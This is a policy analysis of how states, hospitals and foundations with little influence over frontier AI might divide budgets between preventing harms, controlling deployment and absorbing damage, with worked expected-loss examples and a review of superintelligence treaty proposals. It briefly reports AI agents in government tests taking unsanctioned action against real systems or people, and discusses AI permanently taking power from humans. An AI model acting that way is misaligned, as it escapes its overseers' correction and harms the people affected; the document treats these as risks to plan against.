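# How actors with little influence over AI development should divide effort between preventing and absorbing its harms

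## Who has little leverage over AI, and what they can do about its harms

A low-leverage actor is a state, organisation or person that cannot, acting alone, change what frontier developers build or release. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, and today they work mainly in the United States and China. Nearly everyone else is a low-leverage actor. A finance ministry in Montevideo, a city council, a hospital or a family charity can still do something about AI's harms, but each has limited money, staff time and political goodwill to divide among three approaches. It can push for fewer dangerous systems, control which systems people use where it has authority, or prepare to absorb damage and recover from it.

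As of December 2026, AI computing power is highly concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A UN scientific panel estimated that the top two countries have roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). The best public model on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, on the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall, are not far behind. Raschka measured how long before each open model's release a public proprietary model had first reached the same score. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company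 Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model. The gap in hacking skills was wider in October, at six to seven months by the estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though Kimi's weights came out after that. Labs may also hold stronger models privately, so these figures may understate their lead. Still, a capability that an American company sells under its own terms in spring may be free to download by autumn. Attackers can run such a model from any country, but only one or two governments have laws that could bind its developer. Most other governments have had little part in international discussions of AI. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, as Secretary-General António Guterres noted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global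 Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### What "little leverage" means

People use "little leverage" to describe three situations that call for different responses. A state may be weak alone but not when it acts with others, it may be weak even when it acts with others, or it may have leverage that it isn't using.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the best picture of how little states with weak influence over AI can do alone. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are developed, but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how models reach users. The definition does not depend on wealth, and the sample includes Kenya and Nigeria. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI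 and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less computing power than the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a middle power acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain frontier labs. Only 22% of the provisions in the sample are in binding law, and the only jurisdiction that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models is the European Union, which combines 27 countries.

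But pooling leverage has limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty run by an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China. Other states might join the council if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Thirty poor countries with small markets and no chip industry would have neither, however well they coordinated.

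Rich coalitions face different obstacles. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He doubts this will happen, because there is no business case to put to a treasury and the project would need around three million advanced American chips, which the US government could block it from buying.

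Pooling resources can bring benefits other than influence. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the November 2026 summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models. These would give countries basic computing power of their own, but no say over what a frontier lab trains next.

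Some countries also have leverage they are not using. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada are neglecting options available to them, and in the Reed interview he pointed to the bottlenecks that European, South Korean and Japanese firms already occupy in advanced manufacturing. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers self-sufficiency out of reach for most countries but allows that some control and leverage are possible. Almost every public evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found has no power to act on its own findings, and a national parliament could presumably change that without foreign approval.

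It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an actor has no leverage over AI or has leverage that nobody has tried to use. The difference still matters for how the actor should spend its resources. A country with untested leverage should probably find out how much influence it provides before concluding that it can only prepare to absorb AI's harms.

### Four actors and four harms

Four imaginary actors make the choice concrete, and the comparison will keep coming back to them.

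One actor with little leverage over AI is a middle power of eight million people, with a population between those of Singapore and Switzerland. It has competent ministries, a cyber agency and a seat at most international meetings. It cannot influence a frontier AI developer on its own, but it might as part of a coalition.

A low-income state has few regulators and little money. Its people probably use AI less than people elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half the population in some countries. Low use gives little protection, because criminals abroad can use AI to attack the state's banks even if the state has bought no AI itself. Models also perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean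 creoles, according to a brief from the UN-backed scientific panel quoted by allAfrica.

A regional hospital buys software from vendors who build on AI models that neither they nor the hospital control. Unlike a government, the hospital can't use diplomacy to influence how those models are developed. But it does decide which tools its staff may use on the wards and what they do when the computers fail.

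The small foundation gives away a few million dollars a year. It has no territory to defend, so it is the only one of the four actors that can fund any option almost anywhere, such as researchers in California, lobbying in Brussels, or the hospital's generator.

We also consider four harms, all of which appear in some form in the report by Bengio and colleagues, along with others such as scams, influence operations and plain unreliability. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, people use AI to break into computer systems, steal from them or shut them down. This is already happening. AI companies have reported in their own security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. In an AI-assisted biological attack, AI helps someone make or spread a pathogen. The evidence for this harm is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because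 they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Economic loss and dependence are slower harms. Workers and firms lose income to AI, the profits go abroad, and public services come to rely on a foreign supplier who can raise the price or cut off the service. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that worry less theoretical. Leicht told Reed that countries without frontier models will by default get all of the risk and very little of the benefit. That forecast is contestable, but it is a clear statement of the fear.

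Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Researchers have seen at most partial examples of this. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, of nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These cases are warnings that fall short of loss of control, which would require that nobody could end the run.

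### Prevention, deployment controls and absorption

Prevention means reducing the chance that anyone in the world creates a dangerous AI capability, or that the capability spreads. An ambitious example is the superintelligence treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The middle power could have its diplomats argue for such a treaty, and the foundation could fund research on how to verify one.

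Deployment controls are rules and technical limits that an actor sets on which AI systems people use within its reach, who uses them and for what. In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier lab's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the right to say "no more" has to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reports. Such a switch would make Barbados safer, but the lab could still sell the same model to everyone else.

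Absorption means reducing the damage after a harm occurs, by resisting it, keeping essential functions running, recovering and adapting. Suppose criminals use AI to break into the regional hospital's systems and encrypt its patient records. If the staff have a rehearsed plan and can work on paper for a week, then restore the records from a copy the attackers could not reach, the hospital has absorbed most of the harm. The copy and the plan are recovery capacity, the part of absorption that restores functions after they fail.

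Much of this division follows Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, who trace harm along a chain with five links. Someone develops a capability. It diffuses to users. Somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm results, and a wider impact follows from that. Measures that act on development or diffusion are "capability-modifying". Measures further down are adaptation, and the definition is strict: adaptation lowers the expected damage while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has the same split between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the case of the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, and the essay gives part of the credit to speed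 limits, safety campaigns and new norms about drink-driving. (It also credits crumple zones and airbags, which are changes to the car itself and so sit awkwardly on the adaptation side.)

Adaptation divides into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying their effects. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the three with spear phishing, fraudulent email written for one particular victim, which they assume AI now lets criminals produce automatically. Avoidance means making the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep its staff's names and contact details private, and the state can deter criminals by making punishment credible. Defence means lowering the odds that the emails work, through training, warnings on suspect messages and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the damage once a thief has got in. For example, a company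 can plant false documents on its own servers so that the thief cannot trust the stolen files.

The scheme stretches to larger harms, as these examples from the same paper illustrate.

| | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields until the systems prove trustworthy |
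| Defend | Finding and patching vulnerabilities; sharing information about threats | Human approval of major decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Removing harmful AI systems from critical roles; shared incident reports |

The right-hand column describes a gradual loss, in which institutions hand over decisions to AI because it looks cheaper or better. The remedies in that column assume that some agency can still remove an AI system from use. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is worth its cost, or that the threats are likely. They offer a way to think of options and do not rank them.

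### Where the boundaries blur

A measure counts as prevention here only if it changes what AI can do in the world or who can get hold of it. Patching causes the most confusion, because a hospital that installs a security update does prevent an intrusion into its own systems, and any IT manager would call that prevention. But the AI model that can find such holes is as capable as before, as is every copy of it, and a neighbouring hospital that skipped the update is no safer. Bernardi and colleagues list patching under defence for this reason, and this report counts it as absorption, as a way of resisting harm.

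Deployment controls are harder to place in the chain. A hospital that bars a chatbot from triage limits diffusion, but only within the hospital. A national rule against automated decisions in courts or power stations restricts use, and Bernardi and colleagues would class it as avoidance. A kill switch limits use before harm occurs and contains the damage afterwards.

If one small country attaches conditions to a purchase, the developer can comply for that customer alone or decline the sale, but if enough large markets attach the same conditions, the developer may change the model for everyone, which turns a deployment control into prevention. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, seems to want something like this. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a voluntary declaration, to gain access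 to markets. Whether this would work is disputed, and Schwab and colleagues report both sides. One argument is that European rules change little besides paperwork, because a company can sell the same model everywhere with different documents. The reply is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs too much to be worthwhile.

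Conversely, absorption sometimes benefits people far beyond the actor who pays for it. Suppose the small foundation funds a repair to free software that hospitals on every continent use. Nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers, but the repair doesn't make any AI system less capable or harder to obtain, so it is absorption by the definitions above.

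## How to compare a unit of effort across the options

The small foundation could spend a million dollars on research into verifying a superintelligence treaty, or on repairs to software that hospitals use. To choose, it needs a common measure of what each would achieve. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) is a good place to start. It describes three layers of defence that a disaster must get past before it kills everyone. People can prevent the disaster. If it happens anyway, they can respond before it becomes global. If it becomes global, some survivors may be resilient enough to rebuild.

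### Three layers and the halving rule

Let c be the chance that a given risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is the product:

p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5% (invented figures), so p is 0.1%. Lowering c by ten percentage points halves p, and so does lowering e by only 2.5 points. The size of a cut in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to its effect on p, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three factors people can halve the most times with the money they have.

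Some factors barely change however much effort goes into them. A space agency can scan for large asteroids and perhaps deflect one, which lowers c. Governments can secure food production for the dark years after an impact, which lowers e. But if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one, so g is close to 1, and nobody knows how to lower it much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore put effort into prevention and resilience but not response.

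They recommend paying for all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk, because returns diminish. The first money spent on a layer buys the cheapest improvements, and after a while another layer offers as much per dollar. A budget can run out before that point, so they add that spreading effort over all the layers tends to be optimal if and only if the total budget is fairly large.

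Because of this condition, advice that is right for the world can be wrong for a small actor. Suppose the world ought to spend $10 billion on each layer and actually spends $10 billion on prevention, $10 billion on response and $4 billion on resilience. A donor with $1 million who copies the ideal split gives two thirds of it to layers that already have enough. The donor should give the whole $1 million to resilience, because it is far too small to use up the cheap options there. A small actor may also be unable to change a factor that a larger one can. A superpower might halve c with one export rule, while a city council could spend its entire budget without changing c, which is effectively fixed for the council, as g is in the asteroid example.

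One objection to the halving rule is that it counts only extinction, although milder disasters are much more likely. With the figures above, out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain a catastrophe, 20 contain a global catastrophe and one ends in extinction. Halving c prevents 100 catastrophes, including ten global ones, and halves the extinction risk, whereas halving e only halves the extinction risk. If each halving takes the same effort, anyone who also cares about milder disasters should prefer prevention to response, and response to resilience.

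The objection is right as a correction to the formula, and it applies to every government, since governments care about much more than extinction. But it supports AI prevention less than it seems to. The two halvings rarely take the same effort, especially for an actor with little leverage. And resilience in the extinction formula means things like refuges and food for a few survivors, whereas a hospital's backups are useful in mild incidents as well as severe ones. So the objection is a reason to move money away from refuges, but some of that money should go to backups. How much should move depends on how much rarer disasters become as they get worse, and the record of past wars and epidemics is a weak guide to that for a new technology.

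### One actor's expected loss

Most low-leverage actors have a more local problem than extinction. For them the product can take this form:

expected loss = chance that a harmful capability exists and spreads × chance that it reaches the actor × damage if it does

We can call the three factors spread, reach and damage. Suppose the regional hospital is worried about AI-assisted break-ins over the next five years. It puts spread at 0.5, reach at 0.4 and damage at $100 million, counting repairs, lost income and harm to patients. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million = $20 million.

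Prevention lowers spread. Deployment controls mostly lower reach. Absorption mostly lowers damage, although patching lowers reach too. Say the hospital has $1 million and three ways to use it, again with invented effects:

| Use of $1 million | What changes | New expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for limits on frontier models | Spread falls from 0.5 to 0.4999 | $19.996 million |
| Keeping vendors' AI agents out of patient records | Reach falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | $15 million |
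| Offline copies and rehearsals on paper | Damage falls from 100 to 60 | $12 million |

The lobbying saves the hospital $4,000. The other two options save it $5 million and $8 million. If the hospital buys both of those, its expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.3 × $60 million = $9 million. This saves $11 million, less than the $13 million total of their separate savings, because each option leaves a smaller expected loss for the other to reduce.

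The fixed factor differs from harm to harm. If the dangerous capability is in an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, spread is 1 and no treaty can reduce it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) disputes the common assumption that nobody could manage a loss-of-control incident and that damage is therefore the fixed factor for that harm. An actor therefore has to calculate what a unit of effort saves for each harm separately, then add up the results. Backups may score well because they help both in a cyberattack and when a foreign supplier cuts off a service.

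The product measures slow harms poorly. A country that drifts into dependence on foreign AI may never have an incident that "reaches" it on a particular day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fills a similar gap with a separate term for existential outcomes that happen without the specified catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A ministry could do the same and estimate the harm from dependence directly, year by year.

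### Lowering the odds or shrinking the loss

Economists have an older version of this choice. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, as savings for medical bills do. Prevention, deployment controls and patching are forms of self-protection, while backups and reserves are forms of self-insurance.

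If only the average matters, a 10% cut in the probability of a loss is worth exactly as much as a 10% cut in its size. An actor that can't bear the worst case should not treat them as equal, as an example in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) shows. Someone has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Paying 30 lowers that chance to 35%, which cuts the expected loss from 65 to 35, so the protection exactly pays for itself. But if the loss still happens, they end up with 70 instead of the 100 they would have had without the protection. Suppose the same 30 instead buys self-insurance that shrinks the loss from 100 to about 54. The average result is the same, but if the loss happens, they end up with about 116.

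Money spent on making a harm less likely is gone if the harm happens anyway, which leaves the actor poorer when it does. Economists have known since the 1980s that a more cautious person may for this reason rationally spend less on self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, as Peter recounts. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), a paper on American health insurance, gives a related rule for dividing money between self-protection and self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss. When a risk-averse person has divided their spending optimally, the last dollar of self-protection cuts the probability of loss by a larger percentage than the last dollar of self-insurance cuts its size. A hospital that would close after a $100 million loss should therefore require more from lobbying, and even from patching, than the halving rule does.

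*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these ideas to whole countries, which usually have no insurer to turn to. In its example, an island floods every other year without dikes, every six years with six-foot dikes, and every eleven years with fifteen-foot dikes. The islanders can also insure themselves by storing food, and better dikes reduce how much they must store each dry year. To have 100 pounds of food in a flood year, they must store all 100 in the single dry year between floods if they have no dikes, 20 pounds in each of five dry years with the six-foot dikes, or 10 pounds in each of ten dry years with the fifteen-foot dikes.

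Governments can easily overlook that saving. Suppose one ministry builds the dikes, another fills the stores, and the stores make up for flood losses completely. People then live as well in wet years as in dry ones, so the dike ministry sees no gain from fewer floods. The gain goes to the other ministry, which can store less food. A dike ministry that ignores this gain will stop building altogether. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments pay too much attention to insurance and too little to reducing the chance of a loss.

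That result comes from a model, not a survey of actual budgets. The islanders also control their own dikes, whereas a middle power doesn't control how often frontier developers release dangerous models, so the argument gives it little reason to put more into global prevention. The argument applies better to deployment controls. If the interior ministry keeps unreliable AI out of the power grid, the health ministry needs less fuel for its generators, and the finance ministry should count that saving when it judges the restriction.

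### The break-even point

The arithmetic below illustrates how much prevention would have to achieve before a country should choose it over absorption. None of the inputs is a measurement.

Suppose the world's expected loss from AI is 1,000,000 units and a country bears 0.1% of it, or 1,000 units. The middle power of eight million people would roughly fit, since it has about 0.1% of the world's population. If the country spent its budget on absorption, it would cut its own loss by 10%, saving 100 units.

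If the country counts only its own losses, prevention must also save it 100 out of 1,000, so the same budget would have to cut global risk by 10%. If it counts everyone's losses equally, prevention must save 100 out of 1,000,000, which requires a cut of only 0.01%.

These answers differ by a factor of a thousand, entirely because of whose losses the country counts. Two officials could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the budget because one of them thinks the treasury should count only its own citizens' losses. The factor is one divided by the actor's share of the world's loss, so it is even larger for a hospital. If an actor counts only its own losses, the threshold doesn't depend on the actor's size. A hospital that could cut its own damage by 10% would also need a 10% cut in global risk to prefer prevention, and it has a far smaller budget for achieving that cut.

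Pooling lowers the threshold for self-interested countries. Suppose 200 such countries all spend their budgets on prevention and the effects add up. A joint 10% cut in global risk would save each country 100, as much as its budget could save at home, so each budget has to contribute a cut of only 0.05%. That is still five times the 0.01% threshold for a country that counts everyone's losses, and pooling does not lower that threshold. The pool is also fragile, because a country that leaves loses only 0.5 (0.05% of 1,000) and can use its budget to save 100 at home. The effects also may not add up. A coalition of 20 might achieve nothing, while one of 150 might achieve more than its members' separate effects combined, because a developer could not do without its markets.

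The first estimate assumed that the budget could reduce every kind of damage. If only half of the expected loss is absorbable, a 10% cut in that half saves 50, and every threshold above falls by half, including the pooled one, which falls to 0.025% per country. Copying can raise the thresholds. If the country publishes its recovery plan and nine similar countries use it at no extra cost, each cutting its own damage by 10%, the same budget saves 1,000 worldwide. The country's own saving doesn't change, so copying matters only if it counts the other countries' savings.

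| Cut in global risk needed to match absorption | Country counts only its own losses | Country counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Half of the loss is absorbable | 5% | 0.005% |
| Nine similar countries copy the defence | 10% | 0.1% |
| Both | 5% | 0.05% |

The 10% cut in damage is a guess. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". If the budget cut damage by only 2%, the thresholds in the first row would fall to 2% and 0.002%.

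The arithmetic has a weakness on the prevention side too. With a threshold as low as 0.01%, somebody can defend almost any lobbying trip, because nobody can observe a change that small in global risk. So an advocate who counts everyone's losses should be able to explain, step by step, how the money would change a developer's or a government's decision, and how likely each step is. Prevention can also backfire, for instance if a badly drafted rule pushes developers to release less information about their models.

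### Comparative advantage

When several actors face the same risks, they can do better by dividing the work according to comparative advantage than by each choosing in isolation. Each actor then does the job for which it gives up the least.

Suppose one unit of a foundation's effort averts 6 units of harm if it goes into prevention research and 3 if it goes into hospital backups. One unit of a hospital's effort averts 1 unit of harm through lobbying for prevention and 2 through backups. Although the foundation is better at both prevention and backups, it should leave backups to the hospital. If each has one unit of effort and splits it evenly, together they avert 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 6 units of harm. If the foundation does only research and the hospital does only backups, they avert 8.

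Ihori and McGuire see something like this in the alliance between the United States and Japan. American military spending mainly lowers the risk of an attack, while Japan's spending on its own defense mainly reduces the losses if one happens. In their model, both partners do better with this division than they would alone, though they may quarrel over who does which job, since the cheaper one leaves more money for everything else.

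An actor's advantage often comes more from its position than its skill. Only the hospital can drill its own ward staff in working without computers, and a country that controls a bottleneck in the chip supply chain has a way to gain influence that a richer country may lack. The foundation's advantage is that it can fund work anywhere, but it has to consider what others would fund without it. If a government is about to fund the software repair anyway, the foundation's money adds much less than estimated above. A country that plans to specialise also depends on what others do, because the division of labour protects it only while its partners keep doing their part.

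### When to concentrate and when to spread

In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that people whose gifts are small relative to a cause should give everything to one charity. A donor who ranks the aid agency CARE above the American Cancer Society wouldn't change that ranking on hearing that a stranger had just given to CARE. The donor's own first gift to CARE shouldn't change it either, so the second gift should also go to CARE. The charity evaluator GiveWell argues that large funders have better reasons to diversify, because they can't spend all their money well on the most important problem and their programmes may help one another.

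Whether an actor is small in this sense depends on what it is buying. The hospital's money is negligible in global AI policy, but the hospital is the only funder of its own recovery plan, where returns diminish quickly. In the earlier example, its expected loss was $20 million, and the first million spent on backups and rehearsals saved $8 million by cutting damage from $100 million to $60 million. If a second million would cut damage to $50 million and a third to $47 million, the second would save 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million = $2 million. Keeping vendors' AI agents out of patient records would lower reach from 0.4 to 0.3 and save 0.5 × 0.1 × $60 million = $3 million, so the hospital should do that next. The second million for backups would then save $1.5 million, which is still worth it, but the third would save only $450,000, so it isn't worth spending.

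Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' condition about large budgets holds in both cases, as long as "large" means large compared with the work available in each layer. The hospital's budget is tiny by the world's standards but large in this sense, so the hospital is right to spread it over two layers. The foundation might have the same few million dollars and be right to put all of it into one field, because its money is small compared with whatever field it chooses.

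Testing whether an actor has influence it isn't using is an exception. It can deserve a little money even when it seems to be poor value, because the result affects all later spending.

An argument from diminishing returns also depends on the first unit of effort doing some good, but some defences do nothing until they are nearly complete. To find out which, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, built sets of crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would help, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace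 it.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. Biological scenarios had few such requirements. For cyber and biological crises, governments could also draw partly on institutions they already have. The researchers stress that these results are illustrative, because their own team did the rating, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. Still, the pattern is plausible. A low-income state that can pay for only three of twelve indispensable capabilities would still be unable to respond to loss of control. It would do better to prepare for cyberattacks, where three measures out of twelve may provide a good part of the response, or to share the cost of the full set with its neighbours.

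When nobody can supply numbers like 0.5 and 0.4, a government can use rules that need no probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues compared several in the same exercise. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely cause harm. A worst-case rule favours those that have no substitute in the most severe scenarios. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems ranked first with 32%. A government that can't agree on the odds could start with the capabilities that most of the rules favour, although a cheap measure that helps in every scenario may still be unable to end a crisis.

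### When several layers fail together

The calculations so far assume that an actor can estimate each factor separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they leave out interactions between layers, and they give an example of how much these can matter. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion removed a safeguard against collisions because planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

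*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the effect with numbers. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first. The paper covers techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards in a hospital or a power grid.

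For the hospital, suppose a working backup limits the damage from a break-in to $20 million and a failed one leaves it at $100 million. In tests the backup works nine times in ten, so the average damage is $28 million and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 28, or $5.6 million. But suppose one administrator's password opens both the main systems and the backup, and thieves who get in wreck the backup half the time. The average damage is then $60 million and the expected loss $12 million. The multiplication is valid in both cases, but it requires the backup's success rate after a break-in, and the tests measured its success rate on an ordinary day.

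AI may make shared failures more common if many defences rely on similar models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Forecasting differs from spotting intruders, and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old. But a hospital that buys one security tool built on Claude and another on Gemini shouldn't assume that the two will fail independently.

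Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard whose weaknesses the others don't have can be worth more than a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as the rest. A hospital that already runs two AI-based intrusion detectors would probably gain more from a week of practice with paper records than from a third detector, even a very good one.

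## The case for working on prevention from outside the frontier countries

People who urge actors with little influence to work on prevention start from the point that backups and rehearsals help only if a harm leaves people able to use them. The draft treaty described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It argues that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes in which people use AI as a tool, such as wars, cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but probably would not recover if AI systems permanently took power away from humans, which would plausibly end in extinction.

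### Harms with nothing left to recover

Not everyone agrees that loss of control would be final. If it would be, reducing its probability slightly can be worth more than good local protection. The MIRI draft asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. For the middle power of eight million people, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Suppose the country could instead spend its budget on backups and reserves that would save 1,000 lives on average. If it counts only its own citizens, it should prefer prevention when the same money would remove more than 1/800 of the extinction risk, or about 0.1%. The self-interested threshold in the earlier arithmetic was 10% because the country could absorb a tenth of what it stood to lose. A country that counted all eight billion people equally would need to remove only 1/800,000 of the risk.

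The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of extinction. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% gets an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and prevention would then have to remove an eighth of the risk. No country of eight million could plausibly do that. Even removing one part in 800 would be hard for a single small foreign ministry, so the argument also depends on weak countries having substantial influence when they act together.

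The MIRI draft gives one reason to think countries outside the frontier might be able to help prevent harm. If the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore needs the cooperation of nearly every country that could host a large data centre, which gives those countries something to bargain with.

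Advocates of prevention think relying on defence is unsafe even when humans stay in charge. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, point out that some technologies appear much easier to use as weapons than to defend against, including biological weapons.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. They reason that these countries can't seriously compete in a race to superintelligence, and that none of them acting alone can make a superpower stop. That may leave them with what they call a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The wager also fails if the winner loses control of its own AI.

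The agreement takes effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, governments can show one another that they are willing to take part, without entering a confrontation they are too weak to win. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada would meet the GDP condition, since they produce a little over a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates, but they have only about 8% of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. Rich democracies could not bring the agreement into effect by themselves, so populous poorer countries would have more bargaining power here than they usually do in AI policy.

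After activation, members control their exports of AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined it.

The agreement also sets red lines for AI research and development and ties a countermeasure to each. When a country outside the verification system crosses an early line, members tighten their export controls. If it goes on to more dangerous work, they impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. A superpower can therefore predict the response to each breach, and because all members act together at every step, any retaliation falls on the whole coalition rather than on one small member.

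Under the most drastic provision, the self-defence clause, members would in extreme cases treat egregiously dangerous AI research as an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack, and could claim the right to defend themselves before the research succeeded. This would stretch international law a long way. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have argued for decades over whether that covers an imminent attack, such as when tanks mass at a border, and training a model looks even less like an armed attack than that.

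If the plan works, each new member makes it harder for other countries to stay out. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, and the last holdout would face isolation. Diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough if countries adopt the plan early. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent victory, and then even complete isolation may not stop it.

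### What the coalition would enforce

Conjecture and ControlAI's text covers how to press reluctant countries into accepting monitoring. It leaves most of the technical rules to a separate verification framework, and offers as an example Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which covers what countries would have to monitor.

The MIRI draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so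 the draft restricts some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Members could withdraw in an orderly way, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also describes an article acknowledging a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

The two plans differ over who moves first. MIRI's draft begins with an agreement between the United States and China, which almost every other country would then join, and its drafters concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since argued that a halt could work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers would control only some of these, because American companies design most of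 the leading AI chips and run the largest clouds.

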